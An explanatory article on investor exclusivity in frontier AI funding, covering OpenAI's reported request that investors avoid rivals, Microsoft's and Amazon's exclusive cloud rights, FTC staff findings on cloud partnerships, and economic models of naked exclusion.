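# Investor exclusivity, the number of frontier AI developers, and safety

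## How frontier AI developers are funded and what exclusivity means

Investor exclusivity is a promise, condition or understanding that an investor in one company will not fund that company's rivals. It matters in artificial intelligence because only a few companies, the frontier developers, train general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available, and several of them depend on investors. Some of these developers have asked investors not to fund competitors. Some large investors, mostly cloud computing companies, have held exclusive rights of their own over the developers they fund. People disagree about whether such arrangements leave fewer companies able to build the most capable models, and whether fewer developers would be good for AI safety, the effort to keep powerful AI systems from causing serious harm. A handful of companies might find it easier to agree on precautions,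 or they might hold power that nobody can check.

### Why developers need outside money

A developer trains a model by running very large amounts of text, images and other data through thousands of specialised chips, often for months. It then needs more chips to respond to the model's users. Developers commonly rent the chips from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which house them in data centres with their own networking, cooling and power.

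In April 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, said that training a then-current model cost close to $1 billion and that he expected the cost to move towards $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, an antitrust agency, quoted him in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a study for which the agency ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic to supply non-public information. One cloud company judged in an internal document that a model's quality now depends mostly on how much computing goes into training it. Cloud companies have an interest in believing this because they sell computing, but they had also staked billions of dollars on it.

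A draft of Anthropic's prospectus for a stock market listing, leaked in September 2026, gives firmer numbers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*, reported that the company spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024. Its revenue was $4.6 billion and its operating loss was $8.06 billion. If the whole computing bill counts as an operating cost, a little over $5 billion went on everything else, including staff. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, attributed $34 billion of the $42 billion loss reported in headlines to an accounting charge. Skilled staff are scarce as well as expensive, and the FTC's staff listed engineering talent, along with computing, among the resources that a partnership with a cloud company could put out of other developers' reach.

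Developers also have to commit money long before they earn it. The leaked draft listed $518 billion in future cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the total in the version that Anthropic filed in October at about $800 billion. According to capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029, although the agreement allows for cancellation. That is $15 billion a year, about double Anthropic's entire computing bill for 2025. But Parekh also found in the filing that Anthropic's revenue had overtaken its computing costs. A developer in that position needs investors more to pay for capacity it has already ordered than to cover its current bills.

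### Who the developers are and who pays for them

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers as of December 2026, have grown on money from outside investors. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. By September 2026 OpenAI had raised more than $180 billion and Anthropic more than $130 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger*. Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market in November. OpenAI was still raising money privately that month, reportedly $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Observers expect it to list in 2027.

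Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also train their own models, and they pay for them out of the profits of older businesses: advertising, software, retail and cloud computing. The sums are of a different order. Alphabet's capital spending in a single quarter of 2024, most of it on servers and data centres, came to $13 billion, well above what Anthropic spent on computing in all of 2025. (Alphabet's servers also run its search engine, YouTube and its cloud business, so the comparison flatters it somewhat.)

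xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is a mixed case. It began with outside investors, among them the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, and then became part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, so xAI now has both a parent and the stock market behind it. It also has a rival for a customer, since the SpaceX that owns xAI is the one that rents computing to Anthropic.

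Several Chinese companies train models close enough to the frontier that a fair count of frontier developers should include them. Alibaba funds its Qwen models from its own business, DeepSeek started with money from a Chinese hedge fund, and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has raised money from outside investors. Any count of frontier developers depends on where the line is drawn, which is a matter of judgement.

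Investor exclusivity can directly harm only companies that need to raise money from investors. Google and Meta do not need venture funding, so those at risk are independent developers and anyone who hopes to start a new one.

### How a funding round works

A private company raises money in rounds by selling new shares to investors it chooses. It usually negotiates the price with one or two lead investors, and the rest invest on much the same terms. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment at a "pre-money" valuation of $730 billion, the agreed value of the company before the new money arrived. Amazon put up $50 billion, and the chip maker Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank put up $30 billion each. With the money added, OpenAI was worth $840 billion on paper. If the whole sum bought shares at that price, the three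 new stakes together made up about 13% of the company.

Because the company chooses its buyers, it can attach conditions to the sale, and it can attach more when investors want to buy far more shares than it is selling. This gives the company leverage when it asks investors for exclusivity.

Investors receive some mixture of shares, influence and information in return for their money. Shares are a claim on the company's future value and often carry votes. A large investor may also get a seat on the board of directors, which approves budgets and major corporate changes, or an observer seat, whose holder attends meetings but has no vote. Information rights entitle an investor by contract to see the company's confidential financial or technical information. An investor can have some of these without the others. For example, Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI in 2024, but a spokesperson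 said at the time that Microsoft would still receive information from the company.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares, Class N, that has the same economic rights as ordinary shares but generally no votes, and is held mainly by its "strategic business partners." EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives those percentages as the two companies' projected stakes in Anthropic after the listing. Google's stake is also capped by contract, according to Fortune (2026). A fully passive investor would have neither votes nor access to confidential information, but a cloud company can get that access through its business dealings with the developer. In the partnerships that the FTC studied, cloud companies could see information such as development methods, plans for new chips, and customer usage and revenue figures,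 and one company described what it learned as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure."

### What different investors want

Venture funds pool other people's money to buy stakes in young companies. Traditionally, they buy large stakes, take a board seat and advise the company. The venture firm Accel owned 11.4% of Facebook when Facebook went public, and an Accel partner sat on the board. Spark Capital similarly led a funding round for Anthropic in 2023, and one of its investors joined the board. Venture firms used to back only one company in each new category because they considered a stake in a direct competitor a conflict of interest. AI funding rounds have become too large for many of these firms. To put more money into Anthropic in 2024, Menlo Ventures had to gather many smaller investors into a "special purpose vehicle", a $750 million fund it set up for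 that one investment.

Sovereign funds invest a state's money. They can write much larger cheques and rarely expect to coach the founders. GIC, which manages Singapore's reserves, led Anthropic's Series G round with the investment firm Coatue, and Microsoft and Nvidia also invested, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). One round can therefore include a state, a financial firm, a cloud company and a chip maker, each with its own reasons for investing.

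Cloud companies and chip makers are strategic investors, investing for business reasons as well as for the return. Much of their money comes back to them as sales. According to public reports up to January 2025, Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. Amazon had invested $8 billion, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud. The FTC's staff called this "circular spending". The arrangement also limits the investor's risk. One cloud company reasoned in an internal document that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

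These motives affect how much an investor gives up by promising exclusivity. Nvidia sells chips to competing developers and would gain little from having fewer of them. A cloud company also wants many customers, but it may have its own model to protect. Venture funds are used to not backing competitors, though this habit has weakened as they have come to fear missing the winner.

### Three arrangements that are easy to confuse

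Under *investor exclusivity*, an investor agrees not to invest in a company's competitors. techyes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* includes an exhibit from the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI that contains a message attributed to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In it, he thinks OpenAI now has the leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to invest in competitors, and adds that "only a select few companies ever get to do that". OpenAI made a similar request to investors in its October 2024 funding round. Such a promise can be a clause in a contract or just a shared understanding that both sides may waive. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that when Sound Ventures, already an investor in OpenAI, wanted to back Anthropic too, it asked both chief executives for permission and got it.

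*Partner exclusivity* restricts the developer, which agrees to use the services of, license its technology to, or sell through only one strategic investor. OpenAI named Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and the two companies reaffirmed this in 2023. They have since loosened the arrangement, and in 2026 OpenAI signed a strategic partnership with Amazon. This kind of commitment does not stop the investor from funding other developers, and Microsoft later bought a stake in Anthropic. It could still hurt rivals in other ways, for example if the cloud company gives its partner priority access to scarce chips.

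Under *withdrawal of information rights*, an investor may fund a rival but then loses access to the first company's sensitive information. Altman described such a policy in sworn testimony in 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sequoia Capital is Reportedly Joining Anthropic’s Latest Funding Round*. He acknowledged that OpenAI did not broadly bar its investors from backing rivals, but said that those with continuing access to its sensitive information would lose that access if they made a non-passive investment in a competitor. He called this industry standard. Losing access probably matters more to a venture fund that wants to be close to the company than to a sovereign fund that reads a quarterly report. An investor can avoid the loss by keeping its stake in the rival passive.

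Of these, only investor exclusivity directly keeps money from a rival. A news story about an "exclusive" deal may concern any of them.

### Foreclosure and concentration

Antitrust lawyers speak of foreclosure when a company's conduct cuts rivals off from a supply, customer or source of money that they need to compete. If a fund turns a developer down because of a promise to OpenAI, but another fund invests on similar terms, foreclosure has not occurred. Foreclosure depends on how much of the available money the promises tie up and whether rivals can compete using the rest.

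To measure how concentrated an industry is, economists and regulators commonly use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). As the law firm Paul, Weiss explains it, one squares each firm's percentage share of the market and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A single firm with the whole market scores 100², or 10,000. Five equal firms have 20% each and score 5 × 20² = 2,000. Three equal firms score 3 × 33.3², or about 3,333. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, the US antitrust agencies presume that a merger between competitors is illegal if it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than a set amount. The previous threshold was 2,500 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). By the new standard, even an industry of five equal developers is highly concentrated. However, the presumption does not apply to an investor's promise, because that is not a merger.

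The index gives little weight to developers with small sales, which is a weakness when assessing safety. Suppose five developers have 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5% of sales, for an HHI of 2,850. If the smallest closes and the others take over its customers in proportion to their size, the index rises by only about 280 points. If one of five equal developers closes, it rises by 500. Yet both closures leave one fewer company that can build a dangerous model and would have to sign any agreement about it. A laboratory that trained a frontier model but sold nothing would not be counted in the index.

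### The chain of claims

People who worry about investor exclusivity and people who place hope in it both argue that it deprives rival developers of money, so some drop out and fewer frontier developers remain. They disagree about whether this makes AI safer, because the remaining companies can coordinate, or more dangerous, because nobody can hold them to account.

Each link can fail even if the others hold. Exclusivity promises may not leave any developer short of money if they bind few investors or if other funding is plentiful. A listed company, for example, can sell shares to anyone, and no rival can get a promise from the whole stock market. A developer short of money may still survive by training more cheaply or finding a rich parent company. A fall in the number of developers might barely change safety if two companies race as hard as five, or if regulation matters more than the number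 of companies. The last link matters even if no investor ever promises anything, because the cost of computing could also reduce the number of developers, and whether having fewer is safer would be just as pressing a question.

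## The exclusivity terms on record

The best-known request for investor exclusivity in AI came from OpenAI in October 2024, when the company raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. People still dispute what OpenAI asked for. The evidence consists of press reports with unnamed sources, sworn statements from the lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI, and a message about a "soft promise" attributed to Altman. Cloud companies' exclusive rights are better documented, because the companies announced many of them, Amazon described some in securities filings, and the FTC obtained internal documents about others.

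### What OpenAI asked of its investors

*OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI*, a Reuters article by Hu, Tong and Cai, reports that OpenAI wanted investors in its October 2024 round, including Thrive Capital and Tiger Global, not to fund five companies it saw as close competitors. Three of these build large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT: Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, a new company started by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The other two, Perplexity and Glean, make AI search products, with Glean's designed for use inside businesses, so the list went beyond frontier developers. The reporters took this as a sign that OpenAI planned to sell more of its own tools to businesses and consumers, since it was forecasting revenue of $11.6 billion for 2025, up from $3.7 billion in 2024.

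The Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal had already published some of the names. The Information, a technology news site, heard of the request from two people with direct knowledge of it and listed the same companies except Glean. One of the two said that investors had no contractual obligation to comply and would not be punished if they later backed a competitor. Hu and colleagues also reported that the request had no legal force and did not cover investments that OpenAI's earlier backers had already made.

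One anonymous investor who had put a large sum into the round told The Information that OpenAI's objection alone would not stop it from investing in a rival, but others may have been more anxious to stay on good terms with OpenAI. For venture firms that already avoided backing direct competitors, the request partly formalised what they already did. Hu and colleagues found it unusual mainly because OpenAI had drawn up a list. The request was more demanding for late-stage investors such as SoftBank and Fidelity, which tend to invest in several competitors. Fidelity already had money in both OpenAI and xAI.

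### Altman's sworn account

Musk and xAI asked a federal court to forbid OpenAI from making or enforcing agreements that bar its investors from investing in its competitors. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) sets out the evidence each side offered. xAI relied on the articles in the Financial Times, Reuters and the Wall Street Journal, and later added sworn declarations. One declarant said it was "common knowledge" among investors that OpenAI had required this promise from anyone who wanted shares in the round. xAI's chief financial officer said that a venture investor in OpenAI had told him it would not invest in xAI because of the condition. But xAI admitted that it could not produce a declaration from any investor. The judge gave the articles little weight and denied the injunction in March 2025.

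At the hearing, xAI urged OpenAI to produce a statement from Altman, and OpenAI did so. Altman denied telling investors that they could join the October 2024 round only if they did not invest in competitors such as xAI, and wrote that to his knowledge nobody else at OpenAI had told them this either. He said OpenAI had instead told certain investors who were due to receive its confidential information "on an ongoing basis" that it "would need to terminate their rights to that information" if they bought a "non-passive" stake in a competitor. He called the restriction necessary to prevent misuse of sensitive information.

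The two versions would affect a rival's fundraising quite differently. Suppose a fund manager holds OpenAI shares, gets no confidential reports, and wants to buy 1% of xAI without a board seat. Under the request that Reuters described, the manager ought to decline. Under the policy that Altman described, the manager can invest, since the stake would be passive and there are no information rights to lose. Now suppose a venture firm does receive OpenAI's confidential figures and wants to lead a funding round for Anthropic and join its board. The request would keep the firm from investing, whereas the policy would let it invest but end its access to OpenAI's figures. A firm that highly values those figures might still stay out, so the policy can also cost a rival some funding, but it would deter far fewer investors than the request.

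Altman's version is broader in one respect, because it covers OpenAI's competitors in general and not only five named companies. The passage the court quoted does not define a non-passive investment or give the number of investors with ongoing access. The judge's summary makes the terms less clear, because it describes the condition as an agreement not to invest in "any competitor" and omits the exception for passive stakes. Under that wording, an investor would lose access even for the 1% stake in xAI.

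Both accounts could be largely true. Altman denied making the promise a condition of investing, but in the quoted passage he did not deny asking for it. Reuters and The Information both reported a request without a penalty, which resembles the "soft promise" in the message from the court exhibits. OpenAI may well have named companies it hoped its investors would avoid, but threatened only investors with information rights, and only with the loss of those rights. xAI's claim that every investor had to accept the promise has much weaker support, because it rests on declarations about what the market believed and what unnamed investors had told xAI.

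### Microsoft's exclusive rights over OpenAI

Microsoft had partner exclusivity, which restricted where OpenAI could buy computing and sell its models. The companies have published summaries of the main terms and later changes, but not the full contracts. The restrictions began in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI had to move its systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. FTC staff found signs in OpenAI's public code that the company was still moving in December 2020, 17 months later. By then, Microsoft had built a supercomputer for OpenAI's sole use and described it as one of the five largest publicly disclosed.

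Microsoft invested again in 2021. In January 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced a further "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment", which Reuters later put at $10 billion. Microsoft (2023) restated the exclusivity broadly, saying Azure would power all of OpenAI's work "across research, products and API services." An API, or application programming interface, lets another company's software send requests to a model and receive its responses. The clause therefore covered the computing OpenAI used both to train its models and to serve its customers.

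By 2025 OpenAI wanted more computing capacity than this arrangement allowed for. That January, Microsoft gave up exclusivity over new capacity in return for a right of first refusal, which gave it the chance to supply any new capacity before OpenAI turned to another provider (Microsoft, 2025). It also approved OpenAI's plan to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. On the same day, OpenAI, Oracle and others announced Stargate, a $500 billion programme of AI infrastructure. GeekWire noted that Microsoft still had exclusivity over the OpenAI API, through which customers buy access to the models, and the right to use OpenAI's technology in its own products.

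A larger revision followed on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business. The new terms removed the right of first refusal, and OpenAI contracted to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, then worth about $135 billion, in the reorganised company. It had invested $13.75 billion up to October 2024, including its share of the $6.6 billion round. OpenAI could now develop products jointly with other companies. Jointly developed APIs had to run only on Azure, but other joint products could run on any cloud.

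Microsoft's API exclusivity and its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property were to last until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can match humans across a wide range of tasks. OpenAI would declare that it had reached AGI, and a panel of independent experts would verify the declaration. The end date of the exclusivity therefore depended on a judgement about how capable the models had become.

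The October 2025 text also stated that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties". The word "now", in a list of changes, implies that the earlier contract had limited Microsoft's freedom to do this. Such a limit would have come closer to investor exclusivity than anything else the two companies published, because it would have restricted the investor from helping to build a rival. The companies did not publish the earlier wording, so it is uncertain exactly what the limit covered. Under the new terms, Microsoft still had to stay within computing limits if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, although these limits were much larger than the computing used to train the leading models of the day. Microsoft also invested $5 billion in Anthropic during 2025.

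### Amazon's deal and the end of Microsoft's exclusivity

Amazon had no stake in OpenAI until February 2026, when it agreed to invest up to $50 billion as part of the $110 billion round. The terms that OpenAI (2026) announced made Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies to build and run AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps). OpenAI also promised to use about 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. It expanded its $38 billion agreement with AWS by $100 billion over eight years, which brought the total to $138 billion, nearly three times the maximum Amazon agreed to invest.

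Only $15 billion of the money was due at once. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes Amazon's disclosure that it paid this sum for preferred shares in the first quarter and signed an "equity commitment letter". GeekWire found in the securities filings that Amazon could have to pay the other $35 billion if OpenAI moved to list its shares or if a milestone, which Amazon redacted, was met. Amazon could also buy the shares earlier. The commitment was to expire at the end of 2028, or sooner if the companies ended a separate, unpublished collaboration agreement. Amazon therefore tied its equity to the commercial partnership. The filings also omit what would count as a material breach and which events would release Amazon from its obligation.

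*Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that Amazon had paid in full by the end of July. It paid $13.7 billion of the remainder in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after that. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not disclose which milestones had triggered the payments.

The distribution term was awkward for OpenAI because Microsoft still had exclusive rights of its own. On the day of the Amazon announcement, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement with Microsoft to explain how the two sets of rights fitted together. Microsoft's exclusivity covered "stateless" APIs, in which an application sends a request to a model, gets a response, and the connection ends. The system that Amazon and OpenAI were building for Amazon's cloud was "stateful", meaning it would keep track of earlier work and could use it in later steps. Any stateless calls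 to OpenAI's models that resulted from the Amazon partnership would run on Azure. Frontier would stay on Azure too, even when AWS sold it.

Within three weeks, Microsoft was considering suing Amazon and OpenAI over this arrangement, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Tanna's *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026). The dispute concerned whether OpenAI could offer Frontier through AWS when Microsoft's contract required customers to access the models through Azure. Microsoft executives reportedly thought the workaround was not feasible and would breach the spirit of the contract, if not the letter. "We will sue them if they breach it," said a person familiar with Microsoft's position. Reuters could not verify the report. Business Today's *Microsoft weighs legal action over OpenAI-AWS deal* (2026) reported that Microsoft publicly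 expressed confidence that OpenAI would meet its obligations.

The October 2025 agreement let OpenAI serve jointly developed products on any cloud only if they were not API products, so much depended on what counted as an API. An agent that remembers its earlier work looks like a different product from a bare API, but it still has to call a model at each step. Jackson (2026) reported in *Could Microsoft sue OpenAI over $50bn AI deal with Amazon?* that Amazon and OpenAI said they were building a system that worked around the Microsoft contract. No court ruled on whether the system succeeded in doing so, because Microsoft took no legal action (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

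The companies renegotiated instead, and on 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) posted the same amended terms, which let OpenAI serve all its products on any cloud. Microsoft lost its exclusive right to sell the models, and in exchange it stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue from the OpenAI products it resells, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). Microsoft's share price fell by about 3% that day, as The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* reported, which suggests that investors thought the exclusivity was worth more than the payments.

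Microsoft remains a major shareholder in OpenAI and its "primary cloud partner". New OpenAI products appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, now up to a total cap. These payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress, so a declaration of AGI would not end them.

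The amendment removed Microsoft's objection to the Amazon deal and left Amazon's exclusive right to distribute Frontier in place. It also shows that partner exclusivity can end soon after a developer gets other offers. Microsoft still had exclusive rights under its contract in February 2026, but gave them up two months after a competing cloud company offered OpenAI $50 billion.

### What the FTC's staff found in the cloud partnerships

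The companies chose what to publish about these deals, which is why the FTC staff's January 2025 study is valuable. The staff read internal documents about the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The documents only go up to September 2024, so the study describes Microsoft's rights before the later changes.

The FTC staff found that the cloud companies had less formal control over the developers than the size of their investments might suggest. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had only an observer seat at OpenAI, although one person had earlier sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. The cloud companies had other ways to influence the developers. In at least one partnership, the cloud company's leaders could consult with or advise the developer, and at least one partnership required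 the developer to give advance notice of important decisions. The staff added that companies had used these rights to varying degrees. Some companies recognised in their documents that the cloud company might one day buy its partner outright, while others were less receptive to the idea.

The exclusivity terms the staff described bind the developer. Several partnerships restricted how a developer could share the benefits of the deal with other cloud companies. Some also contained parity terms, which require a developer to treat its partner's cloud at least as well as other sales channels. One cloud company said it had sought, among other things, access to new models at the same time as others, the same features, and equal treatment on pricing and marketing. In at least one case, a developer could not release a model through its own API before the model was available on its partner's cloud,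 and could not keep a substantially better version for its own customers. Such a term removes much of the advantage of selling directly, though it does not prevent the developer from dealing with other companies.

Anthropic had two cloud investors, so neither could be its only supplier. Amazon was its "primary" provider, and Anthropic had reportedly committed to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years from September 2023. At least one cloud company had said publicly that separate teams handled its investments and its cloud contracts. Internal documents from more than one company suggested that the two were linked, and one cloud company listed the opportunity for a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. The staff thought such commitments could keep a developer with its investor's cloud even without an exclusivity clause, particularly if the developer hoped for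 more investment later.

The cloud companies also gained access to technology. One of them called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model could compete. At least one had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. In at least one partnership, one company's employees worked inside the other. The cloud companies' partners received computing discounts, some much larger than those cloud companies advertise, though the staff could not compare them with what other large customers had negotiated privately.

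The FTC has to protect trade secrets, so the staff blacked out many specifics, including details of how the partners share revenue, the subjects on which one cloud company has input, one company's remarks about a possible acquisition, and the name of the company behind most of the quotations. The staff also often wrote "at least one" partnership instead of naming it. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the parity clause bound OpenAI or Anthropic, or which cloud company planned to train on its partner's outputs. The wording of the exclusivity between Microsoft and OpenAI is public only because the two companies had announced it themselves.

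The study cannot establish what OpenAI asked of its investors, because the FTC sent no orders to venture funds and OpenAI's and Microsoft's submissions ended the month before the $6.6 billion round.

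## The case that exclusive funding shuts rivals out

An investor who promises not to fund a company's rivals gives up the chance to profit if one of them does well. Economists ask what the company has to pay for that promise, and whether shutting out the rival is worth the price. Scholars associated with the University of Chicago argued that the price would normally be too high. Later economists found that in some circumstances a company can buy exclusion for little or nothing. Their models are the best theoretical support for the fear that exclusivity could deprive AI developers of funding.

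### The Chicago objection

Aaron Director and Edward Levi raised the objection in 1956, and Richard Posner and Robert Bork developed it in the 1970s. It concerned customers who agree to buy from only one seller. Suppose a monopolist asks its customers not to buy from a newcomer. Customers who agree will keep paying the monopoly price, so they want compensation. But they lose more from that price than the monopolist gains, because they also buy less, and nobody gets the value of the purchases they no longer make. The monopolist therefore can't afford to compensate them all. Posner and Bork concluded that antitrust law should ignore such contracts, since a company that signs one probably has a more innocent reason.

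The same reasoning applies to investors. A fund that promises OpenAI not to back xAI gives up whatever it expected to earn from xAI, and will want at least as much in return.

The objection is somewhat weaker for investors than for customers. If losing a developer makes AI more expensive, AI users pay the higher prices, and they have no part in the negotiation between OpenAI and its investors. OpenAI could therefore gain more from exclusion than its investors lose. The investors would share in OpenAI's gains, but those in the October 2024 round bought only about 4% of the company and so would receive only about 4% of any gain.

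### Naked exclusion

*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991), named for contracts whose only purpose is to keep a rival out, found a gap in the Chicago argument. The Chicago scholars assumed that the incumbent (the established company) had to compensate every customer, which is true only if a rival could survive by serving just one. Many businesses have a minimum efficient scale, a level of output below which their average costs are higher than a larger competitor's. If a market has 100 customers and a rival needs 15 of them, the incumbent has to sign up only 86. The other 14 can buy from the rival, but they are too few to keep it in business.

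For a frontier developer, the equivalent of this scale is the money it needs to train a competitive model. Suppose there are ten investors of equal size and a rival needs money from six of them. Each investor will gain 3 if the rival raises enough money, and the incumbent will gain 20 if it does not. Paying all ten investors 3 each to promise not to fund the rival would cost 30, which is more than the incumbent would gain. But the incumbent needs only five promises, because the other five investors cannot fund the rival by themselves. Five promises cost 15, which leaves the incumbent with a profit of 5.

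The five investors who sign break even, while the five who do not sign lose 3 each and receive no compensation. Before compensation, the investors lose 30 in total and the incumbent gains 20, so the deal is profitable for the incumbent only because it covers just half of the total loss.

The more money a rival needs, the cheaper it is to exclude. If a rival needs *k* of the ten investors, the incumbent has to sign 11 − *k* of them, at a cost of 3 × (11 − *k*). Excluding a rival that needs nine investors costs only 6, while excluding one that needs four costs 21, which makes exclusion unprofitable. If the rival needs only one investor, the incumbent has to pay all ten, and the Chicago objection holds in full.

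A company raising money can get investors to promise exclusivity without paying them cash. When demand for its shares is high, it can reserve places in the round for investors who make that promise. This costs the company money only if it could otherwise have sold the shares at a higher price.

### How expectations and timing lower the price

The incumbent may not even have to pay 15. Suppose it approaches all ten investors separately on the same day. An investor who expects at least five others to sign expects the rival to fail whether or not they sign too, so they lose nothing by signing and will do so for a token payment. If all ten think this way, all ten sign, although they would all be better off if they all refused. If each expects the others to refuse, they all refuse and the rival gets its money. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what investors believe about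 each other.

In 2000, Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected the original analysis, which had not properly separated an incumbent that offers everyone the same terms from one that can pay some people more than others. In the first case, exclusion works only if the investors fail to coordinate. If the incumbent offers all ten investors 1 each and they agree to refuse, exclusion fails. In the second case, the incumbent can offer 3, or slightly more, to five investors and nothing to the rest. Those five have no reason to refuse, even if all ten have talked beforehand. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000), in a reply also titled *Naked Exclusion*, thanked Segal and Whinston for improving their analysis.

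Exclusion can cost the incumbent even less if it approaches investors one after another. Suppose everyone can see who has signed, and the first five investors have all refused. The incumbent now needs all of the remaining five. It can pay them 15 and still profit, so it will, and the rival will fail. The fifth investor can work this out in advance. Its refusal would not save the rival, so it may as well sign for a token payment. The incumbent then needs only four of the last five, and a refusal by the next investor would not save the rival either. The same reasoning applies to every investor back to the first, so the incumbent gets its five promises for almost nothing.

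Rasmusen and colleagues gave a more extreme example, in which the incumbent could not afford to pay for all the signatures it needed. It has to sign 90 of 100 customers, each of whom loses 14 by signing, and exclusion is worth 10 per customer. Paying 90 customers in full would cost 1,260 for a gain of 1,000. But suppose the incumbent has already spent 980 to sign 70 of them. It now needs 20 of the remaining 30, which would cost 280 and bring in another 300, so it would go ahead. The next ten customers can see this and will sign for nothing. Once everyone expects the plan to succeed, the first 70 will also sign for nothing.

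Laboratory experiments support parts of the theory. In *Naked Exclusion in the Lab* (2014), sellers who approached buyers in sequence excluded rivals significantly more often than those who made all their offers at once. In another experiment, *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) let some buyers talk before deciding. Talking made exclusion less likely when the seller had to offer everyone the same terms. Among buyers who could talk, exclusion was more likely if the seller could offer them different terms. Both results fit Segal and Whinston's version. But the participants were playing for small stakes under fixed rules, whereas a venture fund can wait, bargain or invent a new kind of deal.

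A funding round has some of the features that favour the incumbent, because the company negotiates with investors individually, sets the deadline and decides whom to approach first. Rasmusen and colleagues suggested an incumbent could use sudden offers that soon expire to stop customers from comparing notes. They also thought an offer could itself persuade people that exclusion would succeed, since it would otherwise be pointless. Investors who hear that others have received a list of companies to avoid could likewise conclude that exclusion will succeed.

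The main difference is that customers in the model sign binding contracts, whereas OpenAI's request reportedly had no legal force. Such a request can exclude a rival only while investors expect each other to comply or fear losing their place in the next round. If one prominent fund backs the rival anyway, the others may conclude that it will survive, which removes their reason for staying out.

### Penalties for dealing with a rival

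Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton described a different method of exclusion in 1987. In their model, a customer can leave for an entrant but has to pay the original seller a penalty. A simple version has one seller, one customer and one possible entrant. The customer values the product at 100, and the seller can make it for 50. Nobody knows the entrant's cost in advance, and any figure between 0 and 100 is equally likely.

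Without a contract, an entrant whose cost is below 50 wins the customer by charging just under 50. If the entrant's cost is higher, it stays out and the seller charges 100. Each outcome has a 50% chance, so the seller and the customer both expect to gain 25. Now suppose they agree on a price of 75 and a penalty of 50 for leaving. The customer adds the penalty to whatever the entrant charges, so the entrant has to charge 25 or less. The chance of entry falls from 50% to 25%. The seller collects the penalty a quarter of the time and earns 25 on a sale the rest of the time:

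0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 25 = 31.25

The customer still gains 25, so it has no reason to object, and the seller is better off by 6.25. The seller's extra profit comes from the entrant, which has to cut its price to cover the penalty. An entrant with a cost of 40 could make the product more cheaply than the seller but stays out. The contract works even with only one customer, who has nobody to coordinate with.

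The policy that Altman described under oath is closer to this model than to naked exclusion, because investors may back a competitor but lose their information rights if the stake is not passive. Suppose OpenAI's confidential information is worth 4 to a venture fund, and the fund expects to gain 3 from leading a rival's funding round. The fund will stay out unless the rival improves its offer by at least 1, perhaps by selling its shares at a lower price. The rival can still raise the money, but it has to give up a larger stake in the company.

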